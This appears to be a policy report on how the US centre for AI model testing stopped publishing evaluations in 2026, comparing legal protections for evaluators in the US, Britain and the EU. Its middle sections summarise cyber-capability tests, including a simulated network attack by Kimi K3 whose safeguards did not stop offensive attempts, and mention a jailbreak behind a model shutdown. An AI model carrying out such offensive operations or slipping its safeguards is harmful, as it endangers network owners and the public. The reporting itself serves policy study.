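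Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies sixty days to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. The agencies would also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they had to design a voluntary framework for reviewing such models. The framework would let a developer give the government access to a model for up to thirty days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", which the government would help choose. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

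Three agencies lead this work: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian networks. They must consult NIST, but the order does not mention the centre. A year earlier, Lutnick had told the centre to lead unclassified evaluations of national-security risks. The president gave other agencies a classified version of part of that job.

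The order does not make clear who decides what outsiders may see. Under the order, the agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence says that the NSA's director shall make "such a determination" after consulting other officials. In a letter, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, reads this as letting the director decide when sharing is appropriate (Senator Budd's office, 2026). But "such a determination" more naturally refers to the instruction just before it, that the agencies "determine the threshold" for covered models. If so, the director has the final say over which models count as covered, and the three lead agencies decide together what to share. Either way, the order names only developers and researchers as recipients, not the public.

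The order's classified process covers only cyber capabilities, and nothing in the order forbids the centre from publishing unclassified reports on those or any other risks. Officials who wanted the reports to stop had to tell the centre separately.

Within a week, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order, according to unnamed people quoted by Hindustan Times. The centre went on testing models for the government. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, saying that the whole administration was "working closely together".

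On 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to a letter from five Democratic senators, released by Senator Schiff's office (2026), the department cited an undisclosed security concern, which officials later described as a narrow "jailbreak" (a way round a model's safeguards). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The government had not published the finding, so the public could not judge whether it justified the shutdown.

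### What came out after the halt

The centre published two more assessments that July. The first covered GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to CAISI (2026), the centre completed it on 8 July and released it on 17 July, more than five weeks after the reported halt. The second, written with Britain's AI Security Institute, covered Moonshot's Kimi K3 and came out on 23 July.

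The centre tested GLM-5.2 with ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Testers give the model a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes it, and the model tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of possible milestones the model reaches, from crashing the program to taking control of it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports scores of 21.4 per cent for GLM-5.2, 40.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

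The Kimi K3 assessment included a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about twenty hours. On average, the model reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. The testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

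| Work | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 reports | November and December 2024 | Published with Britain |
| DeepSeek report | September 2025 | Published |
| Kimi K2 Thinking report | December 2025 | Published, with censorship results |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro report | May 2026 | Published |
| Most of the 40-plus completed evaluations | By May 2026 | No public report known |
| Announcement of testing agreements | May 2026 | Published, then removed |
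| GLM-5.2 report | 17 July 2026 | Published, without a censorship section |
| Kimi K3 report | 23 July 2026 | Published with Britain, on cyber capabilities only |
| Framework for reviewing models before release | Around 1 August 2026 | Withheld |
| Cyber assessments under Order 14409 | From summer 2026 | Classified |

The July reports show that the halt was not total, or at least not for long. Officials may have meant it to cover only American models, or made exceptions for Chinese ones. They may also have relented after Budd wrote to them on 26 June and praised the centre's reports on Chinese models, which would fit the timing. No public evidence shows which explanation is right.

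Whether a model was open-weight may have mattered as much as its country of origin. In early August, officials told AI companies that open-weight models were exempt from the new review framework, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. GLM-5.2 was open-weight, and Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights by 27 July. If the exemption already applied in July, the centre could have reported on both models without involving the process that the security agencies were building. Officials also said in August that they were considering ending the exemption.

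The centre published less about each model than before. The GLM-5.2 report has sections on general capabilities, hacking, agent security, and safeguards, but none on censorship. The Kimi K3 assessment covers only cyber capabilities, and the testers explain that how the model was hosted limited which tests they could run. It is unclear whether the centre tested either model for censorship and withheld the results, or didn't test for it.

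The timing of the centre's reports does not fit a temporary halt. Officials reportedly told the centre to stop while they implemented the order, which set a deadline of 1 August for the new process and framework, but the two known reports appeared before that date. The latest sign of publication is an update to the Kimi K3 page on 12 August. NIST published a manual on planning AI evaluations in September, but it contains no results for any frontier model. By 8 November the centre had "stopped publishing its research", according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. It is unclear whether the centre has resumed its model reports since then.

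### A new name and an informal chain of command

Fall resigned in July, about three months after becoming director. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head of the centre while continuing to run the agency.

In late September Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). By 30 September NIST had put the new term on its long-standing web page about AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). The change also gave the centre its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one seems to have come without a new mission.

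On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists its leaders as the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior defence official and the head of the government's personnel office, none of whom comes from the Commerce Department.

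A month later, two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to an unidentified White House office. Critics worried that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry, though the story gives no example of this. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

Under an informal arrangement, a White House official could ask for a report to be held back without signing a refusal, because NIST's director and the commerce secretary are still formally responsible for the centre. Congress or a court would then find it harder to establish who made the decision.

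The same story misleadingly calls the centre "an independent division of the Commerce Department". The covers of the centre's reports place it within NIST, and the story also mentions that the centre's acting director heads its "parent institute". The centre appears to have none of the four protections that can make an evaluator independent.

### Why the reports stopped

Security is the most respectable explanation, and it is partly convincing. If testers find that an unreleased model can break into a common type of server, a detailed report could help attackers before anyone has fixed the weakness. Developers also hand over confidential information, and might stop doing so if the government published it. By June the administration had seen demonstrations that models such as Mythos Preview could carry out cyberattacks.

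But these concerns justify withholding methods and details, not every summary score. The GLM-5.2 report gave hacking scores for three leading American models, which the centre had tested with some safeguards switched off. If officials could release those figures in July, they could presumably release similar ones for other models already on the market. Security concerns also do not explain why the reports no longer included results on censorship, which would be of little use to a hacker.

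The evidence for rivalry between offices comes partly from unnamed officials and partly from the order itself. Hindustan Times reports that some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model testing, and thought the order gave a new group work the centre already did. The order's text supports the second point, because it gives Commerce only a consulting role. A national-security memo that June also left the centre out of a section on AI threats.

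Moving the work did not necessarily give it to more capable agencies. The NSA has deep expertise in hacking, but the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that the administration had cut the staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had urged officials to preserve the centre's power. It may have valued the testers' skill, or it may have preferred a friendly civilian agency to the security services.

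After the midterm elections in November, the White House replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that he had clashed with others in the administration over how to oversee AI models. Davies could ask for the reports to resume, but it is unclear whether she has.

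Politics explains Burns's removal better than it explains the halt. His former employer was in open conflict with the administration, and he had been in the job too briefly for anyone to judge his work. There is no public evidence that officials stopped the reports because of a particular unwelcome finding, whereas there is such evidence for the formaldehyde draft that EPA held back in 2018. The administration had a general interest in good news about American AI, and both reports that appeared after the halt found Chinese models well behind the American frontier. But that interest would also have favoured publishing evidence of Chinese censorship.

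The lack of a permanent director may help to explain the silence since August, but it can't explain the instruction in June, when Fall was still in charge. An acting director who also runs NIST has less time to argue with the White House over a disputed report, and the centre has lost staff. The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

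The most plausible account combines several of these explanations. Officials used a real security concern to move control of testing towards the White House and the security agencies, and after Fall left, nobody at the centre had enough standing to get its reports released. The claim about officials relies heavily on one newspaper's unnamed sources, although the order's text and later events fit what they said.

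### Letters from Congress

Members of both parties objected. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, Budd supported a role for the NSA and asked only that the centre keep working alongside the security agencies and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese software, and that other researchers build on what it publishes. The argument suited an administration that wanted to beat China, but it gave officials no reason to publish findings about American models that might embarrass a company.

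The five Democratic senators wrote on 3 August, mainly about the Anthropic shutdown. They asked which agencies evaluate models, what role the centre plays and whether independent experts can take part in the classified testing. They wanted an unclassified answer within thirty days.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. He asked why the White House had removed two directors, why the centre had deleted its announcement and why officials had blocked its reports. He also asked whether the centre would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda, and set a deadline of 1 September for answers (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

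Khanna's strongest point is that the administration had stopped following its own plan, under which the centre was to research Chinese censorship, although the plan's words "as appropriate" leave officials free not to publish. He is less careful about Fall. Early in the letter he says that Fall "resigned", but he later describes Fall as ousted. The Associated Press also reports a resignation.

It is unclear whether the administration answered any of these letters. In November the Associated Press asked the White House about the centre and received a general statement about the Super Intelligence Force and American leadership. Officials did not have to reply to the letters, because individual members of Congress cannot issue subpoenas. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and their committee chairs will then be able to demand documents and testimony.

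### The lawsuit over the framework

The administration finished its voluntary review framework around the start of August and decided not to publish it. Officials went over it with AI companies in Washington on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports, citing three unnamed sources, that only participating companies would receive the details.

Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework and related records on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that the government had built a system for deciding who gets powerful AI models and had not told Congress or the public what the rules were. It says a new model may come out every few weeks, so an answer on the usual timetable would arrive too late to be useful. It also points out that OpenAI and two independent evaluators had published detailed accounts of a serious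 AI hacking incident within about six weeks.

In September the group narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse for software flaws, the trusted partners' names and the legal authority for both programmes. It never asked for classified material or the centre's model reports, and NIST is not a defendant.

On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy that it had found thirty records, totalling sixty pages, and was withholding all of them in full, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government withheld them despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

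Courts require an agency to describe the records it withholds, in a list called a Vaughn index. The index in this case lists the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and a seven-page draft executive order from May. The other 28 records are messages to AI companies naming trusted partners. The government says these names come from confidential customer lists. Depending on the record, it also relies on the exemptions for national security, internal advice and information that another statute protects.

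The government's case for withholding the framework looks open to challenge. In early August, a White House official conceded that the document was unclassified, but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The government now claims that it can withhold the framework on national security grounds. The framework may refer to secret thresholds, which officials can properly withhold. They would normally have to release whatever could be separated from those thresholds, but they say that nothing can be.

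The claim that the framework is internal advice has a similar weakness, because officials showed it to companies. The government may reply that the framework was still a draft. A White House official said on 3 August that it was complete, while Forlini (2026) described what the companies reviewed the next day as "the current draft". If a judge decides that the text of 31 July was the version the government adopted, the deliberative exemption should not protect it. No ruling on any of these claims was known by early November.

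If Protect Democracy wins, it will learn how the government reviews models but not what the tests found. Anyone who wants the centre's unpublished assessments would have to request them separately from NIST, which could withhold them by citing classification and the companies' commercial secrets. The government could also argue, as it did successfully over the endangered-species drafts, that an assessment is not final if nobody approved it.

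## The legal footing of AI evaluators in the United States, Britain and the European Union

Neither the American centre for testing frontier AI nor UK AISI, its British counterpart, has a statute of its own. The European Union's AI Office has much stronger powers, including the power to demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. But no law in any of the three places requires the evaluator to publish its findings on a particular model. Bills before the US Congress would make the American centre harder to abolish, but would not require it to publish those findings.

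### Three bills for the American centre

At a hearing early in 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants Congress to write the centre into law, argued that it was "unhealthy" for every new administration to start a new agency, according to the government-technology news site MeriTalk. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the hearing that he also wanted the centre written into law, but thought it should concentrate on technical standards. Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals.

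| Proposal | Evaluations of individual models | Head of the centre | Money and expiry | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Director may publish | Commerce secretary appoints, no fixed term | $20 million a year, ends after five years | House committee approved it in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | No duty to publish | Commerce secretary appoints, no fixed term | $100 million a year plus fees, ends after three years | Sponsors split it into separate bills |
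| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | No duty to publish | NIST's director is in charge | No expiry date | Went to a Senate committee in February 2026 |

Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act has got furthest. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. The House Science Committee voted for the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The text prepared for that meeting, the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would require the commerce secretary to establish the centre inside NIST under another new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. If the bill were enacted, a president could not lawfully close the centre by order until the law expired.

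Under the bill, the director "may" make an evaluation public "as the Director determines appropriate". Unlike the 2002 education act, the bill does not specify that the director can publish without anyone else's approval, so it would not clearly prevent another halt like the one in June 2026.

The bill would also make some of the centre's material harder to get through a freedom-of-information request. Anything a company gave the director would be exempt, and the director could release it only with the company's consent. An agency using this type of exemption does not have to show that disclosure would cause harm. The clause clearly covers a developer's own documents. It is less clear whether the clause covers the centre's test scores, since the company did not write them but the centre could often get them only because the company gave it access. A company embarrassed by a score would probably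 argue that the clause covers it.

The most useful safeguard in the bill is an annual report to two congressional committees. The report would have to compare American AI systems with those of foreign adversaries and describe new capabilities that could affect national security, so the government could not lawfully stay silent about frontier AI altogether. But the commerce secretary, not the director, would submit the report, and it wouldn't have to include results for named models or be made public.

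The bill would bring the centre closer to the White House. The centre's director would join any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council and the White House science office. This would help a director whom other officials ignore. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government forced the company to disable it, yet had little influence on the decision. But this access would not protect the director from White House instructions. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays an October 2026 report by The Information, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and the national cyber director to manage the centre jointly about six months earlier. The White House was also planning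 to move three of the centre's senior officials to its own staff. The bill would not forbid either arrangement.

The $20 million a year is a ceiling, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. It is twice the appropriation for 2026, but Obernolte himself called it insufficient. He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to remove the bill's cap of fifteen specialist hires, then withdrew both. Transformer explains that a House rule limited what the committee could authorise. The bill says only that the secretary "may" study moving the centre out of NIST, although Transformer says it calls for such a study. Any study would have to go to Congress within thirty days. Some legislators have discussed putting the centre in the Energy, State or Defense Department, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth can conflict with finding fault in American products.

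The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a broader discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They released it two days after President Trump's June executive order, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would place the centre in the Commerce Department, without specifying NIST, and have it license private auditors to check how frontier developers manage catastrophic risks. The director would have to publish periodic summaries of the auditors' findings across the industry, but the draft does not require the same for the centre's own model evaluations.

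Two other parts of the draft would probably do more to get findings out. The centre could charge fees to auditors and large developers and spend the money without waiting for Congress to appropriate it, which would make the centre harder to defund. The White House budget office could still slow the spending, as it did at the education institute. Developers would also have to publish the results of their own catastrophic-risk assessments by the day they released a new frontier model, or face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of violation. No official could shelve those results, because the company would publish them itself. The weakness is that the company would be reporting on itself, and it could redact trade secrets and security details if it explained why.

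In the Senate, Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) with one more senator from each party. Under the bill, the centre would mainly provide voluntary guidance. Each company could decide which of the material it supplies is confidential, and only the company and the centre could see that material. NIST's director could release data only after combining it and removing the names. Of the three texts, only this one would keep anything from the White House, but it would do so to protect companies' secrets, and the public could not see the material either.

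The Senate commerce committee approved an earlier version by voice vote in 2024, according to MeriTalk, but that version never became law. The 2026 bill appears to be still in committee. In the House, the sponsors split the Great American AI Act into eleven bills, none of which had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached*). Obernolte said they might get a combined vote in December. The rules for frontier developers and their auditors became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Trahan was rewriting it by 1 December and might go ahead without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control.

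A newer bill would instead make testing compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to their most powerful models for thirty days before release, or sixty if the agency needed longer, and would generally have to follow its recommendations before deploying them. This would give the evaluator power over companies, but the evaluator would be an intelligence agency, and the public could expect to read very little of its work.

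### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves

None of these three texts for the centre would protect its director from dismissal, and since June 2026 Congress has had much less power to add such protection. In 2025 President Trump fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his priorities. The law allowed him to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court upheld that rule.

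On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who use that power must answer to him. On this reasoning, the president must be able to dismiss them at will so that voters can hold him responsible for what they do. The majority overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision.

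The Court did not decide whether Congress may protect the Federal Reserve's governors or the judges of certain specialist courts from removal. In a separate, narrow ruling, it found that the administration had wrongly denied a Federal Reserve official the chance to argue her case before Trump fired her, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. The Court also accepted that some offices may involve no executive power.

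That last point matters most for evaluators. As an example, the Court cited a passage from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that allowed a commission outside the president's control to investigate and inform, because Congress could have given the same tasks to one of its own committees. A body that only tested AI models and reported the results might qualify, but one that licensed auditors, disciplined them and referred developers for prosecution, as the centre would under the Great American AI Act, almost certainly would not. If courts draw the line there, Congress will have to choose between an evaluator with power over companies and one whose head the president can't fire.

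Even a centre that only ran tests would be in a weak position while it was part of the Commerce Department, where everyone works under the president's general control. Its director would probably be an "inferior officer", a lower-ranking official whom a department head appoints. Older decisions let Congress protect some of these officers from removal, but it is uncertain how far the current Supreme Court would follow them.

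*Slaughter* is about dismissal, so it does not directly prevent Congress from requiring reports. A statute could require the centre to publish a summary of each completed evaluation within, say, ninety days, with classified details removed. If the president dismissed the director before the deadline, the successor would still have to meet it, though one who deferred to the president could publish a much blander summary. The Global Change Research Act, which got the 2018 climate assessment published, works roughly like this.

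### Britain's institute inside a department

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no act of Parliament sets its duties. British governments can reorganise their departments largely without legislation, so ministers could close the institute, merge it or change its work by an administrative decision. It has about as little legal protection as the American centre.

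In practice the British institute has been much more stable. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched it in November 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to test for dangerous capabilities. Transformer reports that it has more than three times as many staff as the American centre.

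One change of government is a limited test, particularly as Labour had promised to do more about frontier AI. The institute has not yet faced ministers who disliked its work. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Her dual role probably gives the institute's findings more influence than the American centre's, but it also means that a senior tester works directly for the politician whom a bad result might embarrass.

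UK AISI has no power to demand models from developers, so it relies on their agreement to test them. In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading companies had not yet allowed it to test models before release. Access has improved since. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the American centre.

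Some of the findings become public through these company documents, which no minister controls. But the developer decides what to include, and has little reason to dwell on a weakness it hasn't fixed. The institute also publishes research papers, its testing software and some evaluations of its own. It withheld the names of the five models when it released its first results in May 2024. It named the models in its joint reports with the Americans later that year, and in December 2025 it published a report on trends across more than thirty models. It has said that it keeps some methods secret so that nobody can misuse them or train a model to pass, and that it doesn't certify any model as safe.

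Outsiders can't easily tell who clears the institute's reports. Its publications are government publications, and the technology secretary answers to Parliament for them. No public rule appears to give the institute's director the final word. The detailed terms on which companies give access are not public either, so when a report doesn't appear, a reader can't tell whether a minister didn't want it published, a developer objected or the testers decided against it.

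Anyone may ask for an unpublished evaluation under Britain's Freedom of Information Act. The department that holds it can refuse if release would harm national security, a company's commercial interests or research that is still under way, though it often has to weigh the public interest first. The Information Commissioner can order release, as he did with the environment department's fracking study. In some cases a cabinet minister can override the order, but the courts can review that decision.

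Labour came to power promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. In November 2024 Kyle said that legislation would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, meaning a public organisation that ministers fund but do not run day to day. The government has yet to introduce that bill. Arm's-length status would not by itself guarantee the institute's independence, because ministers appoint the boards of many such bodies and can still control what they publish.

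Parliament went further in 2011, when it gave a statute to the Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the official economic forecasts. The office must publish its reports and lay them before Parliament, and the chancellor can't dismiss its chair without the consent of a parliamentary committee. *Slaughter* has made that combination very difficult in the United States for an agency that enforces the law, but Britain has no comparable obstacle. A later Parliament could repeal the act.

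### Europe's powers and its silence

The European Union regulates frontier models through its AI Act of 2024, which binds developers anywhere in the world if they offer their models in the EU. The AI Office, which supervises these models, is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission created the office by its own decision in January 2024, so it could reorganise it fairly easily. But the act gives the supervisory powers to the Commission, and only the European Parliament and the member states' governments together can take them away.

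Article 92 of the act lets the AI Office evaluate general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The office may test whether a developer is obeying the act if the documents it has requested don't settle the matter, and it may investigate Europe-wide risks from the most capable models. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can then demand access to the model through the developer's software interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and can hire independent experts to do the testing. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

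The British and American evaluators have no such powers. They lose their access if a company takes offence at a report, whereas the AI Office can publish a damaging finding and still test the next model. But the Commission has been able to use these powers only since August 2026, so there is very little practice to judge.

The act is far more explicit about secrecy than about publication. Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. It protects trade secrets and source code, inspections and investigations, and public and national security. These protections are reasonable, but together they could cover most of a typical evaluation report. The Commission must publish a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk, but the act does not require it to publish the findings of an Article 92 evaluation, or even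 to announce that one took place.

Outsiders can request the Commission's documents under the EU's access law of 2001. The Commission may refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. EU courts have often let the Commission presume that whole investigation files are confidential, without examining each document. A journalist who wanted an evaluation of a named model would probably face the same presumption.

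The act contains one check that neither Britain nor the United States has. A scientific panel of up to sixty experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The experts must be independent of AI developers and may not take instructions from anyone in this work. The AI Office doesn't have to open an evaluation in response, but it must tell the board of member states about any measures it takes. An official who wanted to suppress a warning would therefore have to contend with the dozens of scientists who wrote it and perhaps with questions from twenty-seven governments. None of them has to tell the public, and the experts are bound by confidentiality, so the check depends on pressure inside the system or on a leak.

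The Commission also differs from a national government because its members may not take instructions from any member state. An American election can change who runs the centre, but an election in one member state can't change who runs the AI Office. The Commission has political aims of its own, though, including good trade relations with the United States, and most of the models it would test are American.

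### An international report without American backing

Governments also jointly commission one evaluation of AI. The countries at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 agreed to support a regular review of the science of AI risks, which became the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it and UK AISI hosts its secretariat. Governments nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the scientists who write the report decide what it says.

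The United States was one of thirty countries that backed the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, but it did not back the second, published on 3 February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, told Time magazine that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to endorse the final version. The government gave no public reason. It may have objected to something in the text, or it may have been avoiding international commitments, since it was leaving other bodies at the time, including the World Health Organization.

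This falls short of disowning the report, because no American official publicly rejected its findings. It also did the report little damage. About a hundred experts had worked on it and other governments were ready to back it, so the United States could not stop publication. The arrangement suits a review of published research, but it would be much harder to run for tests of unreleased models, because developers would have to trust thirty governments with their secrets.

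### Evaluators outside the executive

If a president can dismiss almost anyone who runs a federal agency, one response is to move AI testing out of those agencies. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose this in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), partly because they expect *Slaughter* to erode neutral technical oversight by agencies. They also cite *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision that stopped courts from deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

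Private firms would do the evaluations. A new federal clearinghouse would accredit them against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that chose to take part and use the money to help new auditors enter the market. It would also assign auditors to developers. At present a developer tests its own model or picks the firm that does, and a firm that wants to be picked again has a reason to be lenient. The clearinghouse would remove much of that incentive by choosing the auditor and handling the money.

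The plan guards better against pressure from companies than against pressure from government. The clearinghouse would be a federal body under government oversight, and accrediting auditors looks a lot like executive power, so after *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss its leaders. A hostile administration could then withdraw a troublesome firm's accreditation or steer sensitive audits to friendly firms, though it would have to act firm by firm and could not silence every evaluator with one instruction.

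Participation would be voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could decline to take part. Gottheimer raises another objection, that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He has a point about some of the most important tests. Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, for instance, requires people cleared to know how such weapons work. Private auditors could still handle most of the rest, such as testing how easily a user can get round a model's safeguards.

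The public would gain little from independent auditors if their contracts bound them to secrecy. The Great American AI Act has this weakness, because the public would see only the centre's summary of audits across the industry. Congress could fix this by requiring every audit contract to let the auditor publish a summary by a set date. The government and the developer could ask for specific redactions, but neither could block publication entirely.

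Congress could also put an evaluator in the legislative branch, as it did with the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president can't dismiss. Such a body could not license auditors or order a company to change a model, because the Constitution doesn't let Congress's own officers carry out the laws. It would need developers' cooperation or a statute requiring them to give it access. But it could test a model and publish the result without White House approval, as long as Congress kept funding it.

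## How evaluations were set aside and which protections held

The table compares ten cases, including the 1970 obscenity commission. In six, the public eventually got the full findings, though sometimes years late or without official backing.

| Evaluation | Who commissioned it | Who set it aside | Means | Legal protection | Did the findings get out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US obscenity report, 1970 | Congress, under Johnson | Nixon and the Senate | Disowned after release | Authors had a dated duty to report to Congress and the president | Yes, through the government printer |
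| US alcohol study | Health department under Biden | Health department under Trump | Final report withheld | None for this study | Yes, as an official draft, then in a journal |
| US formaldehyde assessment | EPA, from 1997 | Officials under several presidents | Repeated reviews, a withheld draft, a plan to drop the numbers | None | Yes, from EPA in 2024 |
| US National Climate Assessment | Congress, by a 1990 act | Bush and Trump administrations | Disclaimer, missed deadline, dismissed authors, deleted website | Officials have a dated duty to report | Yes, five editions, with copies on other sites |
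| Troubled Families evaluation | British communities department | The same department | Delay | Publication protocol without a penalty | Yes, officially, after a leak |
| US education institute's studies | The institute, some on Congress's orders | Education Department under Trump | Cancelled contracts, layoffs | Statute, with a right to publish | Often not, because studies ended early |
| CONEVAL's evaluations | CONEVAL, under a 2004 law | López Obrador, then Congress | Replaced head, withheld money, abolition | Constitutional autonomy that never took effect | Mostly, on its own website |
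| Arlington AI red-teaming report | NIST under Biden | Unnamed officials, reportedly under Biden | Never released | None | Only in part, through the press and one company |
| US centre's AI model assessments | Commerce Department | White House officials under Trump | Instruction to stop publishing | None | A few, mostly on Chinese models |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | About thirty governments | US government under Trump | Declined to endorse | Scientists controlled the text | Yes, in full |

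### Which protections held

The strongest protection in these cases was a law requiring the evaluators themselves to send their findings to the legislature. The obscenity commissioners had this duty, as did the National Academies when they reviewed alcohol for Congress. Officials usually shelve a study by not signing it, but neither of these reports needed a signature. The duty did not require the government to accept the findings, and Nixon rejected those of the obscenity commission.

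A legal duty on officials to report by a set date is weaker but still useful. Such a duty led the Bush administration to produce a climate assessment in 2008, after a court order, and the Trump administration to publish one in 2018 that the president said he didn't believe. Enforcement through the court was slow, and another judge might decide that nobody has standing to sue. More importantly, the duty doesn't determine who writes the report, so an administration can dismiss the authors, choose people it agrees with and still meet the deadline.

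An evaluation body with the right to publish can release a finished report without anyone else's approval. While Bush was president, the education institute used this right to publish disappointing results about one of his programmes. Without it, reports can wait years for release. At the Labor Department's Employment and Training Administration, which studies job training, the head of the research centre could not approve the release of a report. GAO's *Employment and Training Administration* (2010) found that 20 of the 34 research products the agency released in 2008 had waited between two and five years. Those 20 cost about $28 million in total.

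But a right to publish does not guarantee funding for the research. In 2025 the Education Department left the institute's right to publish in place but cancelled the research contracts, so there was often no report to release. A legal basis also gives little protection without money or staff. The education institute and CONEVAL both kept their legal basis while officials cut their budgets, and Mexico's legislators later removed CONEVAL's legal basis too.

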